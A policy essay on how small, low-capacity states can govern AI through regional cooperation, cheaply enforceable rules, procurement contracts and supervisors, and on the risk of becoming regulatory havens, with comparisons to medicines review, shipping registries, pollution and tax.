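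ASEAN members that want stricter rules adopt them alone. Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026 (Kashyap 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Existing systems have a year to comply, plus six months in healthcare, education and finance. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google had asked for an 18-month delay. Vendors in the region now face binding duties in Vietnam and guidance in most neighbouring countries, and the ASEAN network has no power to align the two.

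The Caribbean proposal deals with this by setting a minimum that every state must meet and letting each state go further. Even a low minimum can help members that have nothing in place. Alternatively, the willing states can start without the rest. They would lose some bargaining power but, on the invented figures above, keep most of the saving.

Reliance on donor money is the next weak point. The task force's model for a shared disaster-warning system is a Pacific project that spent about $4.8 million between 2021 and 2024. It served island states with some 2.3 million people, so it cost roughly $2 a head, and no single island could have built the same thing at that price. A shared system like this would give the minister in Shareef's cyclone example a third choice besides a company's secret model and no warning at all. But the project had an end date, and the next one, worth about $5.5 million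 over four years, needed a new grant. A team of software testers will not keep good people if it disbands every four years.

The eastern Caribbean medicines scheme had a better funding model. It began with American aid, then covered its costs with a small surcharge on its members' purchases. Governments that buy AI systems together could do the same, using 2 or 3 per cent of each contract to pay the people who test the systems.

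Small members also worry that the strongest one will set the agenda. In ASEAN the agenda has moved with the chair, which rotates every year. Malaysia made the safety network a priority in 2025, the Philippines turned to small firms and computing in 2026, and Singapore takes over for 2027 with plans for wider use of AI and easier data flows across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). No single state dominates, but a safety project has to continue after the government that wanted it gives up the chair. Hosting the secretariat gives Malaysia a reason to keep the network going, but also more say than Laos over what the network does.

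In the Caribbean, participation was uneven. Public-sector nominees came from seven countries. The list of members includes IBM's vice-president for AI but no Haitian official, although Haiti has more than half of CARICOM's population. This doesn't discredit the recommendations, which are mild towards everyone, but it makes the report's claim that the region "stands as one voice" a hope rather than a fact.

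The hardest part is passing the necessary national laws after states agree. A joint Caribbean assessment of the benefit system would need real case files, and the states sharing them would need compatible privacy rules. The task force found that 11 of CARICOM's 15 members have passed a data protection law, but lists only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica as having one in force with a working commissioner. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 but never brought it into force. The four members without any law of their own include Haiti and Dominica.

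Africa's experience is similar. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications needed for it to take effect. On that timetable, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

### Joint medicines review in southern Africa

The best test of these worries is ZaZiBoNa, a scheme under which the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have reviewed drug applications together since October 2013. The name comes from the first letters of the four countries' names. The scheme later opened to the other members of the Southern African Development Community, and South Africa, which has the region's largest regulator, joined after a few years.

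A company applies to the regulator in each country where it wants to sell and pays each a fee. One regulator writes the first assessment and another checks it. Assessors from all the participating countries then meet, usually every few months, to agree on a single list of questions for the company and eventually make a joint recommendation. Because each regulator still makes its own decision, the four countries needed no new treaty or agency and could start under their existing laws.

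In its first six years or so, the scheme assessed roughly 300 products, most of them generics, and typically took about a year to reach a recommendation. Comparing this with the 1,141 days that South Africa's old regulator typically took doesn't show how much time joint review saved, because the South African figure covers every kind of application and runs to final approval, while the scheme's figure stops at a recommendation. Officials of Zimbabwe's regulator who helped run the scheme are also among the researchers who produced much of the published evidence.

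Joint reviews are likely to save a lot of work for a regulator with a handful of assessors. If every company had applied in all four founding countries, separate reviews would have meant about 1,200 first assessments instead of 300. The true saving must be smaller, because few companies apply everywhere and the meetings take up some of the time saved.

A joint recommendation does not by itself put a medicine on sale in any country. After one was made, some national regulators registered the product quickly while others took much longer, so a quick joint review made little difference to patients in the slowest countries. A company that had not applied in Namibia did not get its product registered there, even if the joint report was good. Regulators who took part have complained that there was no single place to submit an application or follow its progress, and that some authorities did more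 of the work than others.

The effect on national capacity is also mixed. Nine African regulators had reached one of WHO's top two maturity levels by October 2025, but Zimbabwe's was the only one from the four founding states. Joint review may have helped it get there, but it was already one of the stronger regulators in the group. The regulators in Zambia, Botswana and Namibia had not reached the same level after twelve years of shared work. Pooling would probably help a three-person AI unit do its work better without making it much bigger or turning it into a full regulator.

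The African Medicines Agency shows how slow it can be to begin by creating an institution. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021 after 15 states, not including South Africa or Nigeria, had ratified it. The agency, based in Kigali, got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, formerly head of Ghana's regulator, in 2025, more than six years after the treaty was adopted. The four southern African regulators, by contrast, began assessing products as soon as they had agreed to. Even at full strength, the agency will only coordinate reviews and advise, while national regulators continue to register medicines.

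A continental agency can do things that four neighbours cannot, such as assembling specialists for a new vaccine or speaking to a manufacturer on behalf of a large market. The two are compatible, and African officials designed the agency to build on regional schemes of this kind. But the regional schemes came first, which suggests that a government that has to answer a vendor this year may do better to start with its neighbours.

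Joint review will be harder for AI than for drugs, partly because AI vendors usually need no permission to sell and partly because each describes its product in its own way. Drug companies write their files in a common international format, so an assessor in Lusaka and one in Harare can divide a file between them and know where to look. States that want to review AI systems together could make up for both problems by agreeing that none of them will buy a system until the vendor has filled in a common set of documents.

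### What two or three ministries could do without a treaty

The three officials could copy the southern African method on a small scale. They would ask which neighbouring ministries are considering the same product, or one that runs on the same model, and propose dividing the tests among them. One ministry might compare decisions in two languages, another might check the chat window's answers, and a third might ask the vendor's European customers for their reports. Each would share its results and make its own decision.

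Before signing the contract, the ministry should secure a clause that lets it share evaluations, error reports and notices of changes with other governments in the region. Vendors commonly treat test results and prices as confidential, and a ministry that has accepted such terms can't show its neighbours what it found. The case files can stay in the country, which avoids most data protection problems, because the partners need to know how often decisions changed but not whose they were.

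Sharing results also lets ministries learn more from small samples. Suppose four ministries run the same version of the system in the same language, and each rechecks 75 refusals and finds no mistakes. One ministry alone can conclude only that the error rate is very probably below 4 per cent. With all 300 refusals, the limit falls to 1 per cent. This holds only if the four offices are alike in ways that affect the error rate. If one ministry finds six mistakes and the others find none, the partners should stop pooling their results and find out what is different about that office.

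## Rules that a few officials can enforce

Neighbours can share test results, but each government still has to act on them. How much it can do depends on how hard its rules are to enforce, which depends on what an official must know to recognise a breach, what the official must inspect to find one, and what the official must be able to do about it. A speed limit is easy to enforce, since a police officer needs only a radar gun and a book of tickets. A rule that a benefit system must treat applicants fairly is hard to enforce, because someone has to define unfair treatment, find it in thousands of case files and defend the finding against the vendor's lawyers.

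### Ranking AI rules by enforcement cost

The table lists the kinds of rule from cheapest to most expensive. The order is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured these costs for AI.

| Rule | What an official must know | What the official must inspect | What the official must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a visible use, such as face recognition cameras in a market | Whether the use is happening | The place itself, or a complaint | Order it to stop, or prosecute |
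| Disclosure duty, such as chatbots identifying themselves as AI | The required wording | A website | Warn or fine |
| Purchase condition | What the contract requires | Documents and trial results | Withhold payment or switch the system off |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Reports, and complaints that nobody reported | Penalise silence and warn other users |
| Audit | Statistics and how the system reaches decisions | Case files and software logs | Order changes and win an appeal |
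| Testing models before release | AI engineering, and subjects such as biology | The model, with its developer's help | Keep the model off the market |

In an invented example, a small unit has three officials who each work 1,600 hours a year and spend half that time on other duties, which leaves 2,400 hours for enforcement. The country has 60 AI systems that make or recommend decisions about people, 15 of them in government offices. The hours needed to enforce a rule equal the number of checks times the hours per check, plus the number of problems times the hours needed to deal with each one.

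- Disclosure: 60 checks of one hour and ten breaches of five hours take 110 hours.
- Purchase conditions: 15 contracts at 40 hours and two disputes at 40 hours take 680.
- Incident reports: 100 reports at three hours and ten investigations at 30 hours take 600.

These come to 1,390 hours, so 1,010 remain. If an audit takes 200 hours, the unit can do five a year and would need 12 years to audit all 60 systems, so it should audit only those that complaints and incident reports point to. A law that requires officials to audit every system every year would need 12,000 hours, five times the unit's total.

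Industry opposition can put a rule out of reach even when officials have the time to enforce it. India's government once told technology companies to seek its approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). A state with less bargaining power than India is unlikely to do better.

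### What twenty jurisdictions have written

In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the official sources of their twenty jurisdictions for documents, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills, that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that address a risk specific to it. They recorded every provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped find many of the provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

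The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85. The documents mention 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. About four in five existed before AI became part of their work, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Those nine include safety institutes in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia that have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

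Most of the twenty are not low-capacity states. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, and none of the twenty is both small and poor. Kenya and Nigeria come closest, and neither had a binding provision in force. The researchers chose the sample deliberately and warn against generalising from it. They left out rules that apply to AI in general or to personal data, so the 22 per cent does not measure how much legal protection people have. They recorded what the documents require but did not observe whether anyone complies.

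Britain and Canada have institutes that can find a fault in a model but cannot order anyone to fix it. A poorer country with three technical staff would gain little from founding a similar institute. It would do better to give the testing to an office that already has the power to refuse approval, such as the ministry that buys the system or the supervisor that licenses a bank that uses it.

### Bans that somebody would notice

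Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a system from having some capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. More than half don't specify how anyone would detect a breach. Most of the rest leave organisations to monitor themselves, and by the published percentages only about eight of the 127 rely on an outside monitor. Absolute bans are the least likely to include a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 have none.

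Many absolute bans are criminal laws, which rely on victims to complain. This works for some harms. A woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself online will know to complain, even if the police struggle to trace whoever made it. But someone a landlord rejects because of a secret score won't know the score exists, so a ban on secret scoring will produce few complaints however common the practice is.

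A small state can most easily enforce bans on what its own offices do. For example, it can require a caseworker's signature before any refusal of a benefit takes effect. This makes fully automated refusals illegal, and an auditor can check compliance by pulling 50 files. The signature doesn't prove that the caseworker read the application, so the regular recheck of refusals is still necessary. Enforcing a ban on models that can help people make weapons would require a laboratory and the developer's cooperation.

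### Incident reports

Most reporting duties are incomplete. Schwab and colleagues break such a duty into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to an organisation that does not report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's, and the third is a Brazilian rule for the country's courts, which must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours and may have to take corrective action. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions they reviewed had no reporting duty of their own.

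Some governments save money by using an existing reporting channel, and India and Israel have also changed what is reported through theirs. India's computer emergency team already required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidelines now include attacks that use AI. Israel's authority on money laundering has told the businesses that report to it to include suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes. Old channels usually keep their old reporting criteria, however, and so can miss other harms. A system built to catch data leaks, service interruptions or suspicious payments would miss a wrongful refusal of a disability benefit.

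The ministry's government could do the same with its ombudsman. Any office that uses AI to make decisions would report within three days of learning that the system had wrongly left someone without payment for a month, or had made the same mistake about five people. Offices would be penalized only for concealing a mistake. India's AI guidelines similarly propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of punishment. A regulator with few inspectors will learn about most incidents from people who could have hidden them, so it has good reason not to make them afraid to report.

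None of the twenty jurisdictions has assigned any body to combine reports from different organisations and look for a common cause. This is easier in a small country. In a country with six hospitals and eight banks, one official could read every report and notice that the same model had failed at a hospital and a bank.

### Supervisors who already license the firms

A financial supervisor can often act on AI without a new law. Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions includes five documents on AI in finance, none of them a statute. In total, the survey counts 55 provisions as "enforceable soft law", meaning recommendations from a body with power over the organisations it addresses. Fifteen of these come from four of the financial documents, issued in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel. The fifth, from India, contributes none because an advisory committee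 wrote it.

The supervisor already has a list of the firms, regular meetings with them and a legal duty to prevent the harm in question. When it sends banks guidance on AI, they know an inspector will ask about it at the next visit. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A firm that ignores the guidance risks losing its licence, according to the survey's expert reviewers.

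In a country with eight banks, the supervisor could send each bank the same letter asking which AI systems help decide on loans, who can overturn a decision, and how many customers complained last year. One official can read eight replies in a day. The supervisor's staff already have the lending knowledge this requires, and they can ask the banks to explain the software.

The evidence that guidance changes behaviour is thin and comes mostly from interviews. An expert on Chilean regulation told the researchers that the national consumer agency had recommended openness about AI and that businesses resisted at first. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The recommendation is probably the agency's 2022 circular, which the OECD's AI policy database describes as guidance on applying existing consumer rights to AI. We can't tell from one person's account whether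 the recommendation caused the change, because foreign laws and company policies also encouraged disclosure. Still, the example fits the ranking, because anyone can check a chatbot by opening the website.

Regulators can occasionally use existing powers against a foreign company too. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million for breaking local data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute. But Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a company might leave a market as small as Fiji's.

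Guidance also has a democratic drawback, as the Chilean expert conceded, because officials write it without a vote in parliament. A new central bank governor can withdraw it as easily as the last one issued it.

### Regulating by buying

Government purchasing gives officials more direct control than guidance, because the state is a party to the contract. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a UN Development Programme (UNDP) report, draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories. It concludes that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, and that civil servants make others informally, without clear guidance. Participants in Trinidad and Tobago said governments can use purchasing without waiting for legislation, and UNDP adds that accountability is much harder to build in once a government uses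 a system to make decisions.

The governments took part through UNDP's own programme on AI trust and safety, and UNDP helps several of them write their policies. UNDP did not count decisions, so the finding rests on the participants' experience. The finding is still unsurprising, because in a country without an AI law the contract is often the only document that sets out what a ministry's system must do.

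Japan has the most detailed version of this approach, in its Digital Agency's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The guideline creates no duty that a court could enforce against a vendor. Officials fill in a check sheet before they buy, and Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 33 requirements on it. Twenty are standard, six are optional, and seven apply only in certain cases, such as when the system handles personal data. The standard requirements include that the vendor identify the exact model version and design the system so that the ministry can switch suppliers. Hamamoto's company sells AI services to businesses, but the article quotes the guideline closely.

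A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that people who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Vendors also have a commercial reason to comply, since ministries use the check sheet to choose between bids. According to the OECD, all 25 national ministries were using generative AI by September 2025 under the guideline's first edition, so the rules had not stopped adoption. Nobody has shown whether the rules prevented any harm.

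A small state can adopt Japan's paperwork, though it won't be able to reproduce Japan's market or its habit of deference to ministries. The Digital Agency has published a provisional English translation of the paperwork. Japan also has a single desk that advises every ministry on buying AI. In a small government, that desk could be one person whom officials must consult before signing a contract.

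### Four clauses for the benefit system

A contract for the benefit system could put the main protections into four clauses:

1. Before signing, the vendor hands over every test report it holds or can obtain on the system and its underlying model, and lists each difference between the tested version and the one for sale.
2. The vendor gives 60 days' written notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its filters. For the last 30 days the ministry can try the new version on its own cases, and it may postpone the change for six months.
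3. For the first three months the system decides nothing. Caseworkers decide every application as before, and the ministry compares their decisions with the system's. Live use starts only if the system meets a pass mark that the contract states.
4. The ministry may switch the system off at any time and then pays only for the months it has used. Within 14 days the vendor returns all the records in a format that other software can read.

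The ministry should also hold back part of each payment and keep it if the vendor breaks a clause, because suing a foreign company could cost more than the contract is worth.

To set the pass mark, suppose the ministry will accept at most 2 per cent of refusals being wrong. During the trial, a senior caseworker reviews each case that the system refused and a caseworker approved. If the trial produces 300 refusals and the ministry allows one mistake, a system with a true error rate of 2 per cent would pass less than once in 50 trials. But a system with an error rate of 1 per cent, which the ministry would gladly accept, would fail four times in five. With 1,000 refusals, the ministry can allow 12 mistakes. A system with a 2 per cent error rate would then pass about once in 25 trials, and one with a 1 per cent error rate about four times in five. A longer trial is fairer to the vendor and adds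 little work for the ministry, since its caseworkers are deciding the applications anyway.

Vendors often resist promises about accuracy. According to Japan's contract check sheet, a promise such as "at least X per cent" may be impossible because results depend on a model that the vendor did not train. The check sheet suggests asking for technical help to improve the system instead. A trial avoids this dispute because the vendor promises nothing about future accuracy. The ministry declines to start using the system if the trial goes badly, or switches it off later if rechecks go badly.

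Officials can enforce three of the four clauses by reading documents, comparing decisions and stopping payment. The clause on updates is harder to enforce, because a vendor could change the system without telling anyone. The ministry can run the same 50 test cases every month, several times each, and ask questions if the answers change. It could also ask for what Shareef calls escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the system and releases it under agreed conditions, for instance if the vendor goes bankrupt. Two of Shareef's five requirements come with free reference software, which he intends for regulators with about three staff.

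### South Asia in 2026

The past year in South Asia is a rough test of whether narrow rules are easier to put in place than general ones. Shareef's *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (2026) reviews what happened after governments in the region endorsed the declaration of February's AI summit in New Delhi.

| Country | What the government or courts attempted | Position in early December 2026 |
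|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | National AI policy with impact assessments and remedies for people harmed by automated decisions | Second draft in February; a new 16-member committee has until 15 December to write another |
| Pakistan | National AI policy, which the cabinet approved in July 2025 | Stalled; no public record of who sits on its AI council or whether it has met |
| Maldives | AI bill, which the president announced in April | Not on parliament's public list of bills |
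| Sri Lanka | AI policy framework for higher education | Launched in May |
| Nepal | Technology policy for the courts, which allows AI assistance but requires judges to write judgments | Endorsed by the Supreme Court |

The three general frameworks stalled and the two narrow ones went ahead, probably in part because fewer people had to agree on the narrow ones. Pakistan's provinces had not answered the ministry's requests for comments, whereas Nepal's Supreme Court could set a policy for the judges beneath it without asking parliament. The Maldives also took a narrow step while its bill waited. In May it held a seven-day public vote on which of 23 proposed government uses of AI to build first, though Shareef found no final results and no account of which systems are now in service.

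Five countries in one year are a small sample, and Shareef was a minister in one of them. His evidence is about adoption, and nobody has reported whether Nepali judges write their own judgments or Sri Lankan universities follow their framework. Narrow rules may also be easier to adopt partly because they require less of powerful people. The Bangladeshi draft would give people a remedy against automated decisions in general, which neither of the successful policies does.

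### What these rules miss

Rules for banks, ministries and universities mostly miss the companies that build the models. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 97 provisions come from documents about a single sector, such as finance or health. Twenty-five of them apply to AI providers, but only four concern tests of the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. This is less of a drawback for a low-capacity state than it seems. Kenya's general AI bill did not cover foreign developers either, and a bank supervisor can at least require a bank to obtain its supplier's test reports or to stop using a supplier that refuses.

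A small buyer can't dictate terms when it purchases a system. In the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA compiled with Rwanda, small states name limited domestic markets and a shortage of expertise among their main problems. If just two vendors can supply a system and both offer only their standard contract, the ministry may get none of the four clauses in full.

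Some protections need very little from the vendor, though. The ministry can run the three-month trial on a short standard subscription, keep its paper procedure working and decline to renew. Japan's guideline similarly bars officials from putting confidential information into software bought on standard terms. The vendor doesn't have to agree, because the rule binds only the officials. Notice of updates does need the vendor's consent, and a local company that adapts a foreign model for government customers has more reason to give it than the model's developer. If neither vendor will allow even a trial, that is useful for the ministry to know before it hands over its applicants' files.

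Purchasing rules also don't cover AI that the government doesn't buy, such as free chatbots on officials' own phones. A caseworker can paste an applicant's medical history into one without signing a contract, so the ministry needs a staff rule as well. Japan requires officials to take advice from its cybersecurity office before using such services, even when they aren't buying anything.

Private use is a larger gap. Supervisors can deal with banks, insurers and perhaps hospitals, consumer agencies can deal with shops, and criminal law already covers voice-cloning fraud. But an employer who screens job applicants with foreign software usually needs no licence and sells nothing to the state. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can rely only on general law, such as a data protection act with rules on automated decisions, and on a court or ombudsman willing to apply it.

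## The risk of becoming a regulatory haven

Foreign companies can also take advantage of gaps in a small state's rules. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity because its rules, or their enforcement, are weaker than elsewhere. A country with no AI law isn't a haven if it draws data centres with cheap electricity and the companies would have come even if it had such a law.

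Some countries become regulatory havens deliberately, by advertising weak rules to foreign investors. Others become havens because they have rules similar to other countries' but too few officials to enforce them. Their governments may not want the companies that exploit this, and may not know they have arrived. Foreign pressure can persuade a government to stop advertising weak rules, but it doesn't provide the inspectors needed to enforce existing ones.

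A government can also choose light rules on their merits. For example, it might lightly regulate a medical chatbot in districts without a doctor, where the patients who bear the risk also get the benefit. A useful check is whether the government would still allow an activity if everyone it might harm lived in the country. A licence for a chatbot that only foreigners may use would probably fail this check.

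In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold offer a simple model of how regulatory havens arise. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly may leave the market. A haven by design never regulates, while a haven by default regulates but tolerates evasion because stepping up enforcement costs more than it can afford.

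### What could move

| Activity | What it needs from the host | Who would probably bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | A law and a clerk | Creditors and victims abroad |
| Computing | Power, cables, buildings and imported chips | People abroad, and local electricity users if power runs short |
| Risky experiments with advanced models | Computing and a few specialists | Possibly everyone |
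| Services aimed at foreigners, such as fraud or fake nude images | An internet connection | Foreigners |
| Trials on local people | Patients, benefit applicants or road users | The host's own residents |

Online scams aimed at foreigners already operate on a large scale from weakly policed places. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run them. AI lets each worker write to more victims, in more languages.

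Trials on local people are harder to recognise. Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. Kenya suspended it in 2023, after hundreds of thousands of Kenyans had taken part, and in 2025 the High Court ordered the organisers to delete the data. Worldcoin also operated in Germany and Spain, so it was not simply looking for weak enforcement. A ministry could host a trial without noticing if, for example, the vendor offered the benefit system free in return for permission to improve it on applicants' files. The free offer might be the only sign that the applicants had become test subjects.

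### The race to the bottom

The fear of havens rests on three premises:

1. Companies move activities to escape rules.
2. Low-capacity states can attract the activities that move.
3. The host keeps the gains, while most of the harm falls elsewhere.

If all three conditions hold, each government can gain by setting looser rules than the others. The others loosen theirs in response, and rules end up weaker everywhere than the governments would have chosen together.

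A hypothetical example shows why a state might be tempted to become a haven. The state earns $5 million a year in fees from registering companies that use AI to defraud people. The frauds cost victims $100 million a year, and 1 per cent of those losses fall on the state's own residents. The state gains a net $4 million, while the world as a whole loses $95 million. The state profits as long as its residents bear less than 5 per cent of the losses, which is likely in a country of 50,000 people.

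The race to become a regulatory haven differs from the one between the United States and China that dominates arguments about AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use that rivalry to argue against rules, as when OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us". The United States and China want to keep the companies they already have, while a small state would have to attract them from elsewhere.

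### What polluting factories did

Economists have tested the first two premises most thoroughly on pollution. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules in rich countries will push dirty industries towards countries with weaker ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed this research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that strict rules reduce trade and employment somewhat and affect where plants locate in the short run, particularly in a small group of polluting and energy-intensive industries. But these effects are small compared with the general trends in production.

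Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, analysed 79,696 foreign investments in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. They used a gravity model, which predicts investment between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, to look for any further effect of environmental rules. They found no consistent effect for manufacturing as a whole. But when rich countries tightened their rules, investment in polluting industries shifted towards low- and middle-income countries. Investment in new plants in clean industries tended to stay in or move to places with relatively strict rules, perhaps because the plants' owners valued a good reputation or predictable regulation.

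*Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025) used a new index for 111 countries between 2001 and 2018 and found more foreign investment where environmental rules were weaker. The effect was larger in emerging markets and in more corrupt countries. Investment responded more to a country's written commitments than to its enforcement, which the study inferred from the gap between predicted and actual emissions. On this evidence, a country that chose weak rules would attract more business than one that failed to enforce its rules. However, the emissions gap is a rough measure of enforcement, and rough measures tend to make real effects look smaller.

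The debate isn't settled. Karlsson (2025) notes that many recent studies support the hypothesis, but that none uses a trade model consistent with economic theory.

Averages across thousands of investments can also hide a serious local case. In 2009 the United States cut the amount of lead it allowed in the air to a tenth of the previous limit, while Mexico kept the old one. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, traced what happened to the recycling of used car batteries:

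- Lead in the air fell by about 44 per cent near the American plants that the new limit affected, relative to plants that already met it.
- American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014.
- The value that Mexican recyclers added grew by 243 per cent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 per cent in the previous five years. In similar Mexican industries it fell by about 2 per cent.
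- Within two miles of the Mexican plants, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points from 9.5 per cent, relative to places slightly further away. In hospitals serving poorer mothers, it rose by 4.8 points from 12.8 per cent.

Tanaka and colleagues could not measure lead in the Mexican air, because nobody recorded it systematically outside the capital. But the timing, the trade figures and the birth records all support the same conclusion. The rule was not very expensive to obey. One estimate put the cost at a combined $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or less than $700,000 each.

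The batteries went to Mexico partly because American companies had few other places to send them. The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, so most countries may not trade such waste with American companies, and it had bilateral agreements only with Canada and Mexico. Mexico also suffered the harm itself, contrary to the third premise, and in 2015 it introduced a stricter rule for its recycling plants.

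### What ships and profits did

Moving a ship's registration is much easier than moving a factory, because the ship itself doesn't have to go anywhere. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping by tonnage, though few of the owners live there. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. A state with little capacity can therefore host a large industry on paper, which supports the second premise.

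Wrecks made the harm visible to other countries. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports. Their inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban. The authorities also rank flags by their ships' records and inspect ships with poorly ranked flags more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good rankings, because shipowners want a flag that gets them through European ports without delay.

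In a 2008 paper, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied about 4,000 ship inspections by Swedish officials and estimated that a ship had less than half as many recorded faults at its next inspection. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition one year tends to be closer to average the next. A few states still register ships that no other state will take, including old tankers that carry oil for countries under sanctions. Those ships avoid ports with strict inspectors.

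Taxable profits move even more easily than ships' flags. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman compared foreign-owned and local companies within tax havens. In Ireland, foreign companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, many times the ratio for local ones. The researchers concluded that multinationals shifted more than a third of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018, which is consistent with a race to the bottom, although governments also cut rates for other reasons.

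### What limits the movement of AI

AI companies combine both kinds of activity. Moving a registered office is like changing a ship's flag, but a data centre is more like a battery plant.

Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for new coins by solving numerical puzzles, shows how fast computing can relocate. China had nearly half of the world's mining before it banned it in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that Kazakhstan's share rose from about 8 per cent that April to 18 per cent in August. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity, and its grid operator cut the miners off in January 2022. The host country again bore much of the burden of a move prompted by another country's rule.

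AI computing is harder to move because the equipment is so expensive. A Bhutanese official quoted in *Bhutan aims to build USD 450 million data center* (The Bhutanese) put the full cost, including Nvidia's chips, at $40–50 million per megawatt. A 100-megawatt centre would cost $4–5 billion, or $800 million to $1 billion a year if the owner spread it over five years. Running constantly, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $53 million at a hypothetical price of 6 cents each. Free electricity would therefore save the owner only 5 to 7 per cent of the yearly cost of the equipment. A safety rule that cost $1 million a year would add about 0.1 per cent to that yearly cost. An investor spending billions is likely to care more about reliable power and courts that protect property than about escaping such a rule.

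American export controls also cover the best chips. techieray's newsletter *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* reports that officials enforce such controls "one shipment at a time" even while the formal rules loosen. These controls have caused computing to move between countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives so that their company could train models there on Nvidia chips it couldn't easily get at home. They went because of the limit on chips, not because of Malaysia's safety rules.

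Moving does not help a company whose customers are in strict markets, because EU law also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A company that dislikes those rules can keep its products out of Europe without moving. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models there. Lancieri and colleagues also think that American deregulation in 2025 might draw companies to the United States. Most leading developers are already there, so a small state offering light rules would be competing with their home country.

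This could change if the United States or the EU began to block dangerous training runs. A developer that could not legally run an experiment at home would have a much stronger reason to look abroad than one that only has to publish a safety plan.

### Governments that have courted AI companies

Argentina, though larger and richer than most low-capacity states, has made the boldest offer, one that is close to a haven by design. In June 2026, President Javier Milei set out a plan in the Financial Times with three pillars: a commitment to keep AI unregulated, low corporate taxes, and a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run without any human shareholders (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

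The draft law is less radical than this description. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most automated type of company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. Milei argues that a legal category makes such businesses easier to regulate because officials would have a named entity to deal with. Critics reply that the threat of prison doesn't deter software, and that the promoter's liability may not help much once the system makes decisions nobody fully understands. The bill was still in committee in late September (Pessarini, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, 2026).

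A separate Argentine bill, Súper RIGI, offers incentives to industries that barely exist in the country, including AI and semiconductors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). An earlier incentive scheme had already attracted interest. In October 2025, OpenAI and a local energy company signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion. OpenAI would be investing in Argentina while remaining in San Francisco, and the attractions include land, energy and tax breaks.

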